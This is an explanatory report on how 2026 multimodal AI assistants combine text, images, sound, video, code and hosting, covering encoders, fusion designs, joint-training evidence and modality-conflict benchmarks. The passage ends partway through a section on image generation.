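# Multimodal AI assistants: how they combine text, images, video, code, sound and web hosting, and what that changes

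## What counts as a multimodal general-purpose assistant

A multimodal general-purpose assistant is a software product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that takes instructions in ordinary language and works with text, pictures, sound, video and computer code. "General-purpose" means that it is built for many kinds of task. A person can use the same chat window to ask a tax question, send a photograph of a broken tap or request a web page. In 2023 these products mostly exchanged text. By late 2026 they also speak, return pictures and short films, run programs, operate other software and host websites. People tend to describe all of this as what "the AI" can do, but these abilities depend on several quite different technical arrangements.

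The core of a multimodal assistant is a language model, a neural network made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training has tuned to continue a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, or a piece of image, sound or video converted into a comparable form. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Companies measure and price their models in tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's entry for OpenAI's current flagship model, lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens at a time, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

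A modality is a kind of signal that a system takes in or gives out, usually text, still images, sound or video. A model's input modalities often differ from its output modalities. Google DeepMind's data sheet *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as the model's inputs and text alone as its output. It also calls the model natively multimodal, which means that one network learned from several modalities together, rather than separate networks being linked afterwards. A natively multimodal model therefore may not be able to draw or speak. For this reason, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how deeply a model merges its modalities from which ones it takes in and gives out.

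### The model and the product

A language model on its own only turns tokens into more tokens. Everything else a user encounters comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the harness.

Tool calls link the model to the scaffold. A tool call is a structured request for outside software to do something and return the result. For example, Google documents a tool called `google_search(queries)` for its Antigravity agent. When the model outputs a line of that form, the scaffold recognises it, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, so the model never accesses the web directly. In September 2026, Google changed the agent's file tools so that an edit replaces a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Scaffold changes like this alter what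 the agent does without any retraining of the model.

Put tool calls in a loop and the result is an agent: a model that chooses an action, gets the outcome back as new input, and continues towards a goal. Xu and colleagues write one run of the loop as

$$(T, E_0) \xrightarrow{M,H} (\tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

Here T is the task and E₀ is the starting state of the workspace, meaning the files, applications and records involved. The model M and the harness H together turn these into a record of actions and feedback τ, a changed workspace and an outcome O. M and H both appear over the arrow, so a good or bad result can't be attributed to the model alone. Xu and colleagues use "agent" broadly enough to include a question-answering system, provided someone delegates the answering to it and checks the answers. Most people reserve the word for systems that repeat the cycle of action and feedback many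 times.

Models and products do not match up one to one. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes OpenAI offering the same model in ChatGPT Work, in the coding product Codex, and through an API, which lets other companies' software use it. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are a single model under two names; Fable is the version for general use and has tighter safeguards. The listed modalities can also vary with how a model is offered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs for the video model of that name. Google's developer page, also titled *Gemini Omni Flash*, covers a slightly later version available through the API and lists text, images and up to ten seconds of video, but not audio.

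### Four ways of having an ability

When someone says an assistant "can make" something, the simplest possibility is that the ability lies in the model's own weights. For example, when Gemini 3.5 Flash translates a letter, the network outputs the translation as tokens, and only routine software is needed to turn them back into characters.

The assistant may instead hand the job to a specialist model. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, outputs only text, but ChatGPT users still get pictures because the language model writes a description and a different network generates the image from it. A reseller's listing, CometAPI's *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*, includes image generation among the tools the model can call. The picture credit in Franzen (2026), *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, names the image generator as ChatGPT-Images-2.5.

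In a third arrangement, the model writes code or calls an ordinary program, such as a calculator, search engine or plotting library, to do the task. This is easy to confuse with using a specialist model, because both usually start with a tool call. The difference is that a plotting library follows rules that a programmer wrote and anyone can inspect, while a specialist model such as an image generator has learned its behaviour from examples and makes mistakes that can't be traced to a line of code.

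Lastly, the provider may run a service for the user that continues after the conversation ends. The clearest example is a hosted website. This ability consists largely of servers that someone keeps running.

The distinction between "in the weights" and "specialist model" needs a rule, because every network that outputs images has a component that turns its internal numbers into pixels. An and colleagues do not call a design "native" if it adds an output component to a finished language model, and this report uses the same test. Image generation counts as "in the weights" if the component that produces the images was trained together with the rest of the network, and that component counts as a specialist model if it was taken ready-made from elsewhere.

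These distinctions affect how an assistant's abilities change or disappear. A company can quickly replace a specialist model. Google, for example, released a new image model, Nano Banana 2.1, on 6 October 2026 and a new general model, Gemini 4 Argon, a week later, and neither release depended on the other. An ability in the model's weights changes only when the company trains or replaces the model. A tool stops working when an administrator withdraws permission for it, and a hosted service stops when the provider closes it.

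### Four hard cases

When a user of the Gemini app asks for a clip of a dog on a skateboard, Gemini Omni Flash generates the video with its own weights. A text-only model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which handles the rest of the conversation, relies on that specialist model for the clip. It is therefore useful to ask which component a claim about the assistant describes. For example, the user might ask why the dog in the clip has five legs. Unless the scaffold feeds the finished clip back to the conversational model, that model has only its own written request to go on, and its explanation is a guess.

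An assistant can make a chart in two ways. Usually the model writes a few lines of code in a language such as Python, an interpreter runs them, and a plotting library draws the bars. This lets a model that can output only text give the user an image. The library sets the bar heights exactly from the data. The model can still choose the wrong column or formula, but a reader can find that mistake in the code. An image generator can also draw the chart, but its bars only look about right, so code is the better method for most purposes.

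Music requires a further distinction between notation and audio. A language model can write a song in a text format such as ABC, which spells out a melody in letters and numbers. That ability is in the model's weights, but the result is silent until a separate tool, such as a synthesiser program, plays it. The assistant can also pass the request to a music model such as Google's Lyria 3.5, which accepts text and images and produces full-length songs with vocals as stereo audio. Notation specifies pitch and rhythm but not how the singer sounds, which the music model also determines. The claims that an assistant can compose and that it can sing are therefore separate, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

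A published website uses nearly every part of a multimodal assistant. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites*, a user describes a site, tests it in a browser inside the app while ChatGPT builds it, then publishes it to selected people, a workspace or the public. The language model generates the wording and code, and an image model probably generates any original pictures. A tool copies the files to a server, and a hosting service keeps the page available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, credits the model with all of these steps by stating that, with Sites, Astra can "create, host, and share" websites, although OpenAI's servers do the hosting.

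Code is text that can be run, rather than a separate modality. Models take it in and produce it as text tokens, and An and colleagues' comparison of models has columns for text, image, audio and video but not for code. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, does list code separately from text in its tables of what Gemini models take in and give out. There is some reason to do so, since a machine can execute code and a test can show that it fails. But the tables also have separate lines for documents, such as PDFs, and for structured output such as JSON, a standard data format. These are formats a developer may want, not new kinds of signal. Code matters because running it allows a model that outputs only text to produce charts, spreadsheets and working web pages.

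Hosting is even more clearly not a modality, because a modality is a signal and hosting has none of its own. Hosting is also separate from the model. A simple site built with GPT-6.2 Astra would stay up if OpenAI retired the model, and closing the servers would take the site offline without changing the model's weights.

### From GPT-4 with vision to ChatGPT Sites

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users GPT-4 with vision, which accepted pictures and answered in text. GPT-4o followed in May 2024. In its system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, OpenAI called GPT-4o an "omni model" that accepts any combination of text, audio, image and video. The card did not cover image capabilities, and OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation only in March 2025. During 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 models accepted text, sound, images, video and whole code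 repositories, and had built-in tool use. In May 2026 Google added video output with Gemini Omni, which makes video with sound from any mix of inputs. Google promised image and audio output "in time" in *Introducing Gemini Omni*. By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT could also host the websites it built. Both companies released new flagship models in November. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November, after two weeks in which only selected cybersecurity defenders had access, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

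### What current products take in and give out

The leading products have not moved toward a single model that does everything. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text as input and output for that model, images as input only, and audio and video as unsupported. TrustList reports the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a shorter list than GPT-4o had in 2024. The page describes what OpenAI sells through its API, and the model may be capable of more; GPT-4o's image output, for example, stayed unreleased for ten months. But as the products are sold, ChatGPT's voice and pictures come from something other than the flagship model's listed outputs.

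Google divides the work among separate models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has separate entries for general Gemini models, image models, speech models, a music model and Omni, whose latest version dates from 5 November 2026. Google has replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash several times since May, but the later Flash models still take video and Google keeps releasing separate generators, so the same division most likely holds for Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as one for knowledge work and coding. Claude models have taken text and images and answered in text since March 2024, and Fable 5.2 very probably does at least that.

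| Product or model | Takes in | Gives out | By which way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | text, images | text, including code | in the weights |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Images 2.5 (October 2026) | text | images | specialist model |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Voice, Voice with Video | speech, camera video | speech | probably specialist models |
| OpenAI: code interpreter, web search | requests from the model | charts, files, search results | code or tool |
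| OpenAI: ChatGPT Sites | text, files, images | websites, apps, games | hosted service |
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | text, images, sound, video | text, including code | in the weights |
| Google: Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026) | text, images | images | specialist model |
| Google: Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026; version 1.2 in November) | text, images, sound, video | video with sound | specialist model |
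| Google: Gemini 3.8 Live (September 2026) | speech | speech | specialist model |
| Google: Lyria 3.5 (September 2026) | text, images | music | specialist model |
| Google: Computer Use (October 2026) | requests from the model | actions in other software | code or tool |
| Google: managed agents (preview, May 2026) | a developer's instructions | agents that keep their state on Google's machines | hosted service |
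| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | text, images (as in earlier Claude models) | text, including code | in the weights |
| Anthropic: Claude Code | requests from the model | edited files, programs it has run | code or tool |
| Open weights: Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | text, images, video | text | in the weights |
| Open weights: Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | text, images, sound, video | text, speech | in the weights |
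| Open weights: LongCat-Next (April 2026) | text, images, sound | text, images, sound | in the weights |

The open-weight rows, for models whose weights anyone can download, come from a comparison by An and colleagues that runs to May 2026. It includes fifteen models that both understand and generate more than one modality within a single network, but none covers all four modalities. Even the largest, LongCat-Next, is much smaller than Kimi K2.5, which outputs only text. LongCat-Next has 68.5 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Up to May 2026, developers' largest open-weight models accepted many modalities as input but produced only one.

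## How images, sound and video are read by a language model

Kimi K2.5 and similar models output only text, but they can take in images and video because a language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than with text itself. The network first looks up each text token's vector, usually several thousand numbers long, in a table. If developers can turn a picture or a recording into a sequence of vectors of that length, the rest of the network can process them as it processes words.

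### From pixels to tokens

Software first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 256 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 768 numbers. A layer of weights maps those numbers to a vector. The software then adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, because the network otherwise couldn't tell the top left corner from the bottom right. *Omni-C* (Lau, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) cuts the image with a convolution, a small filter that slides across it. The filter moves by exactly its own width at each step, so the patches never overlap.

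The patch vectors go into an encoder, a network that updates each patch's vector using the others. A brown patch might be part of a dog or a sofa, and after a dozen layers its vector reflects what surrounds it. Encoder vectors rarely have the length or arrangement the language model needs, so a projector, often only a layer or two of weights, converts them. The resulting image tokens sit in the input sequence among the words. Most of them can take any value, unlike text tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary.

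Inside the language model, attention relates the patches to the words. The network multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Dividing by the square root of the key length d_k keeps the scores from growing with that length, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token then takes in a weighted average of the values. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a broken tap and asks what is wrong with the handle. The query for "handle" can score highly against the keys of the patches that show the handle, and the word's vector then takes in information mostly from those patches.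 The model learns such matches during training, which adjusts the three matrices to help it predict the answer.

### Contrastive training

Many of the encoders in use descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and contrastive training pulls the two vectors of a true pair together while pushing mismatched ones apart. For a batch of N pairs, let s_ij be the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j. The loss for pictures is

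$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of the N captions. A second loss is calculated the same way for matching captions to pictures, and training lowers the average of the two. With three pairs and every similarity equal, the right caption gets a probability of one third and the loss is 1.10. If the true pairs score 2 and the others 0, the probability rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

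SigLIP, a later encoder family, classifies each picture-caption pair separately as matching or not, so its loss does not depend on comparing all the captions in a batch at once. *OmniVinci* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Nvidia model that takes in pictures, video and sound, and applies the CLIP loss to the picture and soundtrack of the same clip instead of a picture and its caption. In a small trial run, this raised the model's score on OmniBench, a test that combines images with sound, from 39.6 to 45.7.

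CLIP can only score how well a caption fits a picture. To build models that answer questions about pictures, developers attached image encoders like CLIP's to language models. These encoders can miss details such as how many lines cross, because contrastive training rewards only what helps to tell one caption from another, and captions seldom mention such details. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects failures from earlier tests in which vision-language models misjudged overlapping circles, line intersections and numbers of rings. The encoders' training may be part of the reason for these errors.

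### Sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. Most systems first convert it into a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency whose cells record how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The usual version, the log-mel spectrogram, spaces its bands roughly as human hearing does and compresses the range of loudness.

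Lau and colleagues cut the grid of frequency bands and time steps into square patches, as if it were a photograph. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *When Does Sharing Work?*, because a note's overtones lie in bands far apart and square patches separate them. Their filter covers all 128 bands at once and slides only along the time axis, turning up to 1,024 time steps into at most 512 tokens.

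Instead of a spectrogram encoder, a system can use a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of codes and can rebuild the sound from them. The codes come from a fixed list, so a language model can read and output them much like text tokens.

Neither route necessarily preserves tone of voice. Developers often take their sound encoder from a speech-recognition system, which learns to favour words over prosody, the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes an encoder that outputs a transcript together with prosody vectors matched to its words. During training, another network reconstructs the original spectrogram from both, so discarding prosody increases the error.

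### Video and the token budget

A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches forms a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patches. Many systems merge each two by two block of patches into one token, which leaves 1,024 tokens. Each token then covers 32 by 32 pixels, enough to hold several letters of small print on a photographed receipt.

Ten minutes of video at one frame a second is 600 such images, or 614,400 tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra accepted video, that would fill two thirds of its 922,000-token input limit, and an hour would need four times the limit. The amount of computation grows faster than the token count because attention scores tokens in pairs. The ten-minute video has 600 times as many tokens as one image but 360,000 times as many pairs.

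Developers therefore shrink frames, merge them or leave them out. Halving the width and height of each frame cuts the ten minutes to 153,600 tokens. Sun and colleagues also process frames in pairs, so that each token covers the same small area in two consecutive frames, which would bring the total to 76,800. Ye and colleagues capped one stage of OmniVinci's training at 64 frames. Over ten minutes, that is about one frame every nine seconds, and a glass could fall and shatter between two of them. The soundtrack would still contain the crash. At 50 tokens a second, a common rate for speech encoders, ten minutes of sound takes 30,000 tokens, less than half the total for the shrunken and merged frames.

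For the sound to help, the model needs to connect the crash to the right frames. A frame's number alone doesn't determine its time, since the twentieth frame falls at 20 seconds if the software samples one frame a second and at 10 seconds if it samples two. OmniVinci and the encoder by Sun and colleagues instead use time stamps in seconds, which they encode in the vectors by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that depend on the time. Both also interleave the tokens, placing the sound from each stretch of video right after that stretch. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on Dailyomni, a test of questions about videos with sound. A model that received all the visual tokens followed by all the sound tokens scored 54.6. Grouping the tokens by time raised this to 61.0, and adding the rotations raised it to 65.7.

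### Non-native, mid-fusion and early-fusion designs

Designs differ in where the modalities meet. An and colleagues, in their roadmap of May 2026, define three:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_{\text{late}}&=G\big(\text{LLM}(\{P_i(E_i(m_i))\})\big)\\
F_{\text{mid}}&=\text{Backbone}\big(C(E_1(m_1),\dots,E_n(m_n))\big)\\
F_{\text{early}}&=\text{Transformer}\big(\textstyle\bigcup_i T(m_i)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

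Here m_i is the input in modality i, E_i its encoder and P_i its projector. In late fusion, developers connect a finished encoder to a finished language model with a projector, and attach an output part G. An and colleagues don't count this as native modelling; their example is LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023. Mid-fusion keeps separate encoders, but an operation C feeds their output into the inner layers of a backbone built for several modalities. Early fusion has no separate encoders. A single scheme T turns every signal into tokens in one shared space, and one network processes them all from the first layer. Chameleon, a 2024 model for text and images, works this way.

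Some models are hard to classify with the formulas. An and colleagues count Kimi K2.5 as mid-fusion, but they also describe a separate encoder that turns images into vectors for a shared network, which is similar to LLaVA's design. The difference seems to depend more on how much of the training the parts went through together than on how they are connected. The roadmap covers only models with published architectures, so it does not classify the flagship products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

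Late fusion is also easy to confuse with a pipeline. In a late-fusion model, the encoder passes vectors to the language model, and these can carry a speaker's tone. In a speech pipeline, a recogniser first transcribes the speech, so the language model receives only the words.

### The case for joint training

Advocates of native models rely on roughly three premises. The first is that pipelines lose information, such as tone and timing. The second is that pictures, sounds and words describe the same world, so one network can use what it learns from one to process the others. The third is that training on one modality therefore improves performance on others. If all three hold, one jointly trained model should understand more than a set of linked specialist models. The first premise alone would support much less, since a late-fusion model also avoids converting speech to a transcript.

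### Tone and timing

If someone says "great, thanks" after a waiter spills soup on them, the transcript hides the sarcasm. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts a quantity on what a transcript drops:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y)-I(T;Y)$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the right answer. When the difference is near zero, the transcript is enough, and a speech model should behave like a pipeline built on the same language model.

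Billa tested this on four models that take audio directly. For each of the three with open weights, he built a pipeline from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and the language model inside the speech model. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost identically to its pipeline when sorting spoken news items by topic. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Billa also found words of the transcript in the speech models' internal states, and erasing the information about the text made their answers worse.

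Most of the speech models did not beat the best pipeline on tasks where hearing tone of voice should have helped them. At recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the best pipeline scored 51.8% and the open-weight speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the pipeline at 51.9%, and at detecting sarcasm it led by 68.1% to 60.0%. That lead may reflect tone of voice or simply a stronger language model. Billa could not test which, because Gemini is a closed system and a matched pipeline could not be built for it. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of tone.

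The evidence on noise is mixed. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging sentiment fell by 10.2 percentage points and the pipeline's by 2.6. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the reverse for spoken questions in Korean. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that takes in audio directly, beat Whisper plus a closely matched language model at every noise level, with its largest lead in the worst noise. The comparison covered only one speech model, and one likely reason for the result is that Whisper transcribes Korean less reliably than English. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which a speech model identified what a user wanted despite noise that ruined the transcript. In another example, it identified the request but turned "rap" into "rock", a word the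 pipeline got right.

*OmniReasoning* (2026) tested three models on questions about videos, giving them the picture and sound together and each alone. The models answered 42.3–50.1% of the questions correctly with both, 10.9–14.9% with only the picture and 16.3–20.4% with only the sound. Each model's score with both was still 9.9 to 26.7 points higher than its score when counting every question it could answer from either one alone. Many of the questions therefore require a model to combine the two.

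A pipeline of separate models can also combine pictures and sound. Ye and colleagues used such a pipeline to prepare training data for OmniVinci. In one example, a film about the deep sea, a model captioning only the picture took the subject to be human technology, while another captioning only the sound suggested the Earth's interior. A language model then read both captions and produced a correct description.

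### Shared structure

Sun and colleagues published the most direct test of the second premise in November 2026. They started from a SigLIP 2 image encoder and trained a single set of weights on about 170 million image–text pairs, 42 million videos, 42 million sound clips and 30 million clips with matching picture and sound. Each training step combined batches of all four kinds to stop any one modality from dominating. Only the input stage differs between pictures and sound.

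| Test | Shared encoder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet-1K) | 83.1% | 84.1% (SigLIP) |
| Classifying difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 84.1% | 79.3% (SigLIP) |
| Classifying sketches | 72.0% | 75.5% (SigLIP) |
| Matching videos and text (MSR-VTT) | 54.2% | 51.4% (VideoPrism-B) |
| Matching videos and text (VATEX) | 55.1% | 57.7% (VideoPrism-B) |
| Matching sounds and text (AudioCaps) | 42.2% | 41.7% (GLAP) |

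One set of weights can evidently handle several modalities without much loss. Sun and colleagues also claim that training on all the modalities together improves performance on each one compared with training separately, but the table is weak evidence for that. The specialist models learned from different data, so new and better captions could explain some of the gains. The narrow lead on sound also depends on a score adjustment that Sun and colleagues applied only to the sound tests. They acknowledge that specialist models are still better at long speech and distinguishing similar sounds.

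Lau and colleagues got a less favourable result from a smaller encoder trained on unpaired images, sounds and text. Before any further training, its average accuracy was close to a specialist model's on images (35.7% against 36.4%), lower on sound (9.9% against 13.0%) and much lower on text (34.7% against 42.7%). Training a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's output recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy within about a point of the specialist's on images and text and above it on sound. The three modalities also formed separate clusters in the encoder's vector space, and forcing them to share a final layer made performance worse. So the modalities seem to share much of their processing but end up as different kinds of vector.

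### Transfer between modalities

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns anything from images that it can use without them. They trained pairs of early-fusion models at six sizes. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text in the same order, but one received real image patches and the other received a fixed blank vector in place of each patch. Each model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image–text data.

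The two versions performed almost identically on plain text, where the difference in loss averaged −0.006% and never exceeded 0.13%. On written puzzles about space, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks, the largest model scored 44.25% with real images and 39.87% with blank ones, so pictures did improve some reasoning about text. Model size made a much larger difference, since the smallest model with images scored only 15.41%. The benefit of images also varied between sizes and was only about 1.2 points for the fourth and fifth. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the runs to see how much it varies by chance.

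This experiment is less informative about possible harm to language. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised that concern about the usual method, in which developers continue training a finished language model on pictures or sound. One suspected cause is the captions, which don't read like ordinary prose. Both of Wu and colleagues' models trained on the captions, so any harm from them would affect both equally and comparing the models wouldn't reveal it. Their result shows that the images themselves did no measurable damage. Lau and colleagues found an eight-point drop on text, which shows that sharing can weaken language ability, at least in a small encoder.

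Ye and colleagues report that training on videos with their soundtracks raised OmniVinci's score on Video-MME, a test of video understanding, from 61.7 to 63.8, and that adding the combined captions raised it to 67.4. But this compares a model that receives the soundtrack during the test with one that doesn't, so it does not isolate the effect of training on sound on vision. When the test supplied subtitles, adding the soundtrack gained only 0.6 points, which suggests that much of the benefit came from spoken words. On still images, where there is no sound to use, OmniVinci scored about the same as NVILA, Nvidia's earlier vision model, or slightly lower. On reading documents, for instance, OmniVinci scored 91.5 and NVILA 93.7.

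The largest transfer in these studies is from text to the other modalities. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text alone raised its average score on nine reasoning tests by 25.8%. This was a larger gain than full training on sound and video produced, and it took 56.6% fewer GPU-hours. Text-only training also made the model worse at perception, but brief audio-visual training repaired this while keeping 93.5% of the reasoning gain.

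The evidence for joint training is weaker than its advocates suggest. Joint training helps with questions that depend on picture and sound together, and it seems to improve some spatial reasoning. But for many spoken requests, a good transcript works as well, and the best training for reasoning about video may be mostly text.

### When sound, picture and text disagree

A model that takes in video, sound and text may still rely on only one of them. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests which one, using 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a ringing bell, that people can recognise about equally well from video, sound or a written description. Its 255 questions require recognising the subject and knowing a fact about it. Each of the three inputs is either left unchanged or replaced with material about a different subject, which gives eight versions of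 each question. With one set of real clips and one of AI-generated clips, that makes 4,080 test items. Each item offers four answers and an option to abstain.

These are the results for the generated clips when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Inputs replaced | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, average of ten models | 90.0% | 81.2% | 61.6% | 52.6% |
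| Abstentions, human judges | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Abstentions, Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| Abstentions, Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| Abstentions, VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| Average confidence, Gemini 2.5 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.9% |

Text affected accuracy the most. Replacing only the written description lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing only the sound had almost no effect. When only one input was still correct, accuracy was 79.6% with the correct text, 68.7% with the correct video and 36.4% with the correct sound. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on consistent inputs from 90% to 96%, but it also abstained less often when all three inputs were replaced, about half the time instead of four times in five.

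The column for two replaced inputs is hard to interpret because nothing in the material shows which input to believe. The text might be about a dog, the video about a guitar and the sound about thunder. The human judges could still answer, probably because the correct input was usually the only one that matched an answer on the list. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options for two of the models, accuracy in this condition fell by more than 60 points. Some of the abstentions counted as errors here would be sensible in ordinary use, but the errors in the last column can't be excused this way. The written passages may also have been richer than the clips, which would exaggerate the reliance on text. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025.

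Other tests also found that models rely heavily on text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study in which ten models followed the text when it contradicted an image, and notes that audio models similarly rely more on the transcript than on the voice. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a test of 14 models, damaged pictures lowered scores by 1.9 points more than leaving the pictures out, and damaged sound by 2.7 points more than leaving the sound out. But models scored 4.3 points higher with damaged text than with no text. A false caption can therefore mislead a model even when its input includes the correct picture, and an attacker could exploit this.

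### Information a model holds but does not use

When a model ignores the sound in a clip, its encoder may have missed the relevant information, or the information may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the second often happens. Models could describe what was in a clip when asked directly, but gave wrong answers to questions that depended on the same content. As the researchers added modalities, the descriptions stayed accurate while the answers got worse.

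The researchers compared the vector of each input token with the vectors of the words in the model's response and recorded the closest match. They also measured how much attention each input token received while the model wrote. Text tokens received much more attention than video or sound tokens, even when the researchers had inserted text unrelated to the question. Hiding some of the video and sound tokens barely affected the models' descriptions but clearly made their answers worse.

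Their remedy is to have the model describe the sound or picture in words, then answer using both the description and the original input. This improved performance by an average of 7.29% across seven models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average score on four tests rose from 56.4 to 64.0. Extra thinking time doesn't fully explain the gain. On OmniBench, the same model scored 46.6 at first, 48.1 when it could reconsider its answer, and 51.7 when it described the inputs first. Replacing the original sound and video with the descriptions made results worse, so the descriptions evidently leave out something the model can use.

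With this method, a jointly trained model writes out an intermediate step, as a pipeline does, but keeps the signal that a pipeline discards. It is unclear why the models need that step. An, Kim and colleagues suggest that the cause may be building these systems around a language model, the training data, or the difficulty of aligning different kinds of signals, but their experiments do not distinguish between these three explanations.

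## How one system produces images, speech and video

A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and a model generating one has to choose values that are consistent with each other. If a portrait has one brown eye, the other should usually be brown too. The encoders that let a language model read pictures are of limited help because they discard much of the detail a finished picture needs, so generation uses its own methods. Some treat a picture or a sound as a sequence of tokens to predict, while others start from random noise and refine all of it together.

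### Predicting tokens one after another

A language model can generate pictures just as it generates text if the pictures are represented as tokens from a fixed list. An image tokenizer produces these tokens. It compresses a picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of several thousand vectors that it learned in training. The entry's number is the token. A decoder turns a grid of tokens back into pixels.

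Training then minimises the usual language-model loss:

$$L_{\text{AR}}=-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c)$$

Here x_i is the i-th image token, c is the caption, and p_θ is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the correct token. The model generates a picture one token at a time, working through the grid in order from the top left, so a 32 by 32 grid takes 1,024 passes. Researchers call this autoregressive generation, and OpenAI said in March 2025 that GPT-4o made its images this way. The same method produces sound when a neural audio codec replaces the image tokenizer.

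Because the request and the picture are in one sequence, the model can use everything it has learned about language when it generates the picture. But the codebook only approximates fine texture and small lettering. The model also works in a fixed order, and *Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an autoregressive model settles its early outputs before later ones can inform them. If it draws the first letters of a "BAKERY" sign too wide, the Y may not fit, and the model cannot go back and narrow them.

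### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software mixes a real picture x with random noise ε, and the network predicts the noise:

$$z_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\varepsilon,\qquad L_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_s,s,c)\big\|^2$$

The number ᾱ_s sets how much of the picture survives at noise level s, from nearly all of it to nearly none. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction. Flow matching, a closely related method, mixes picture and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the picture:

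$$z_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,x,\qquad L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

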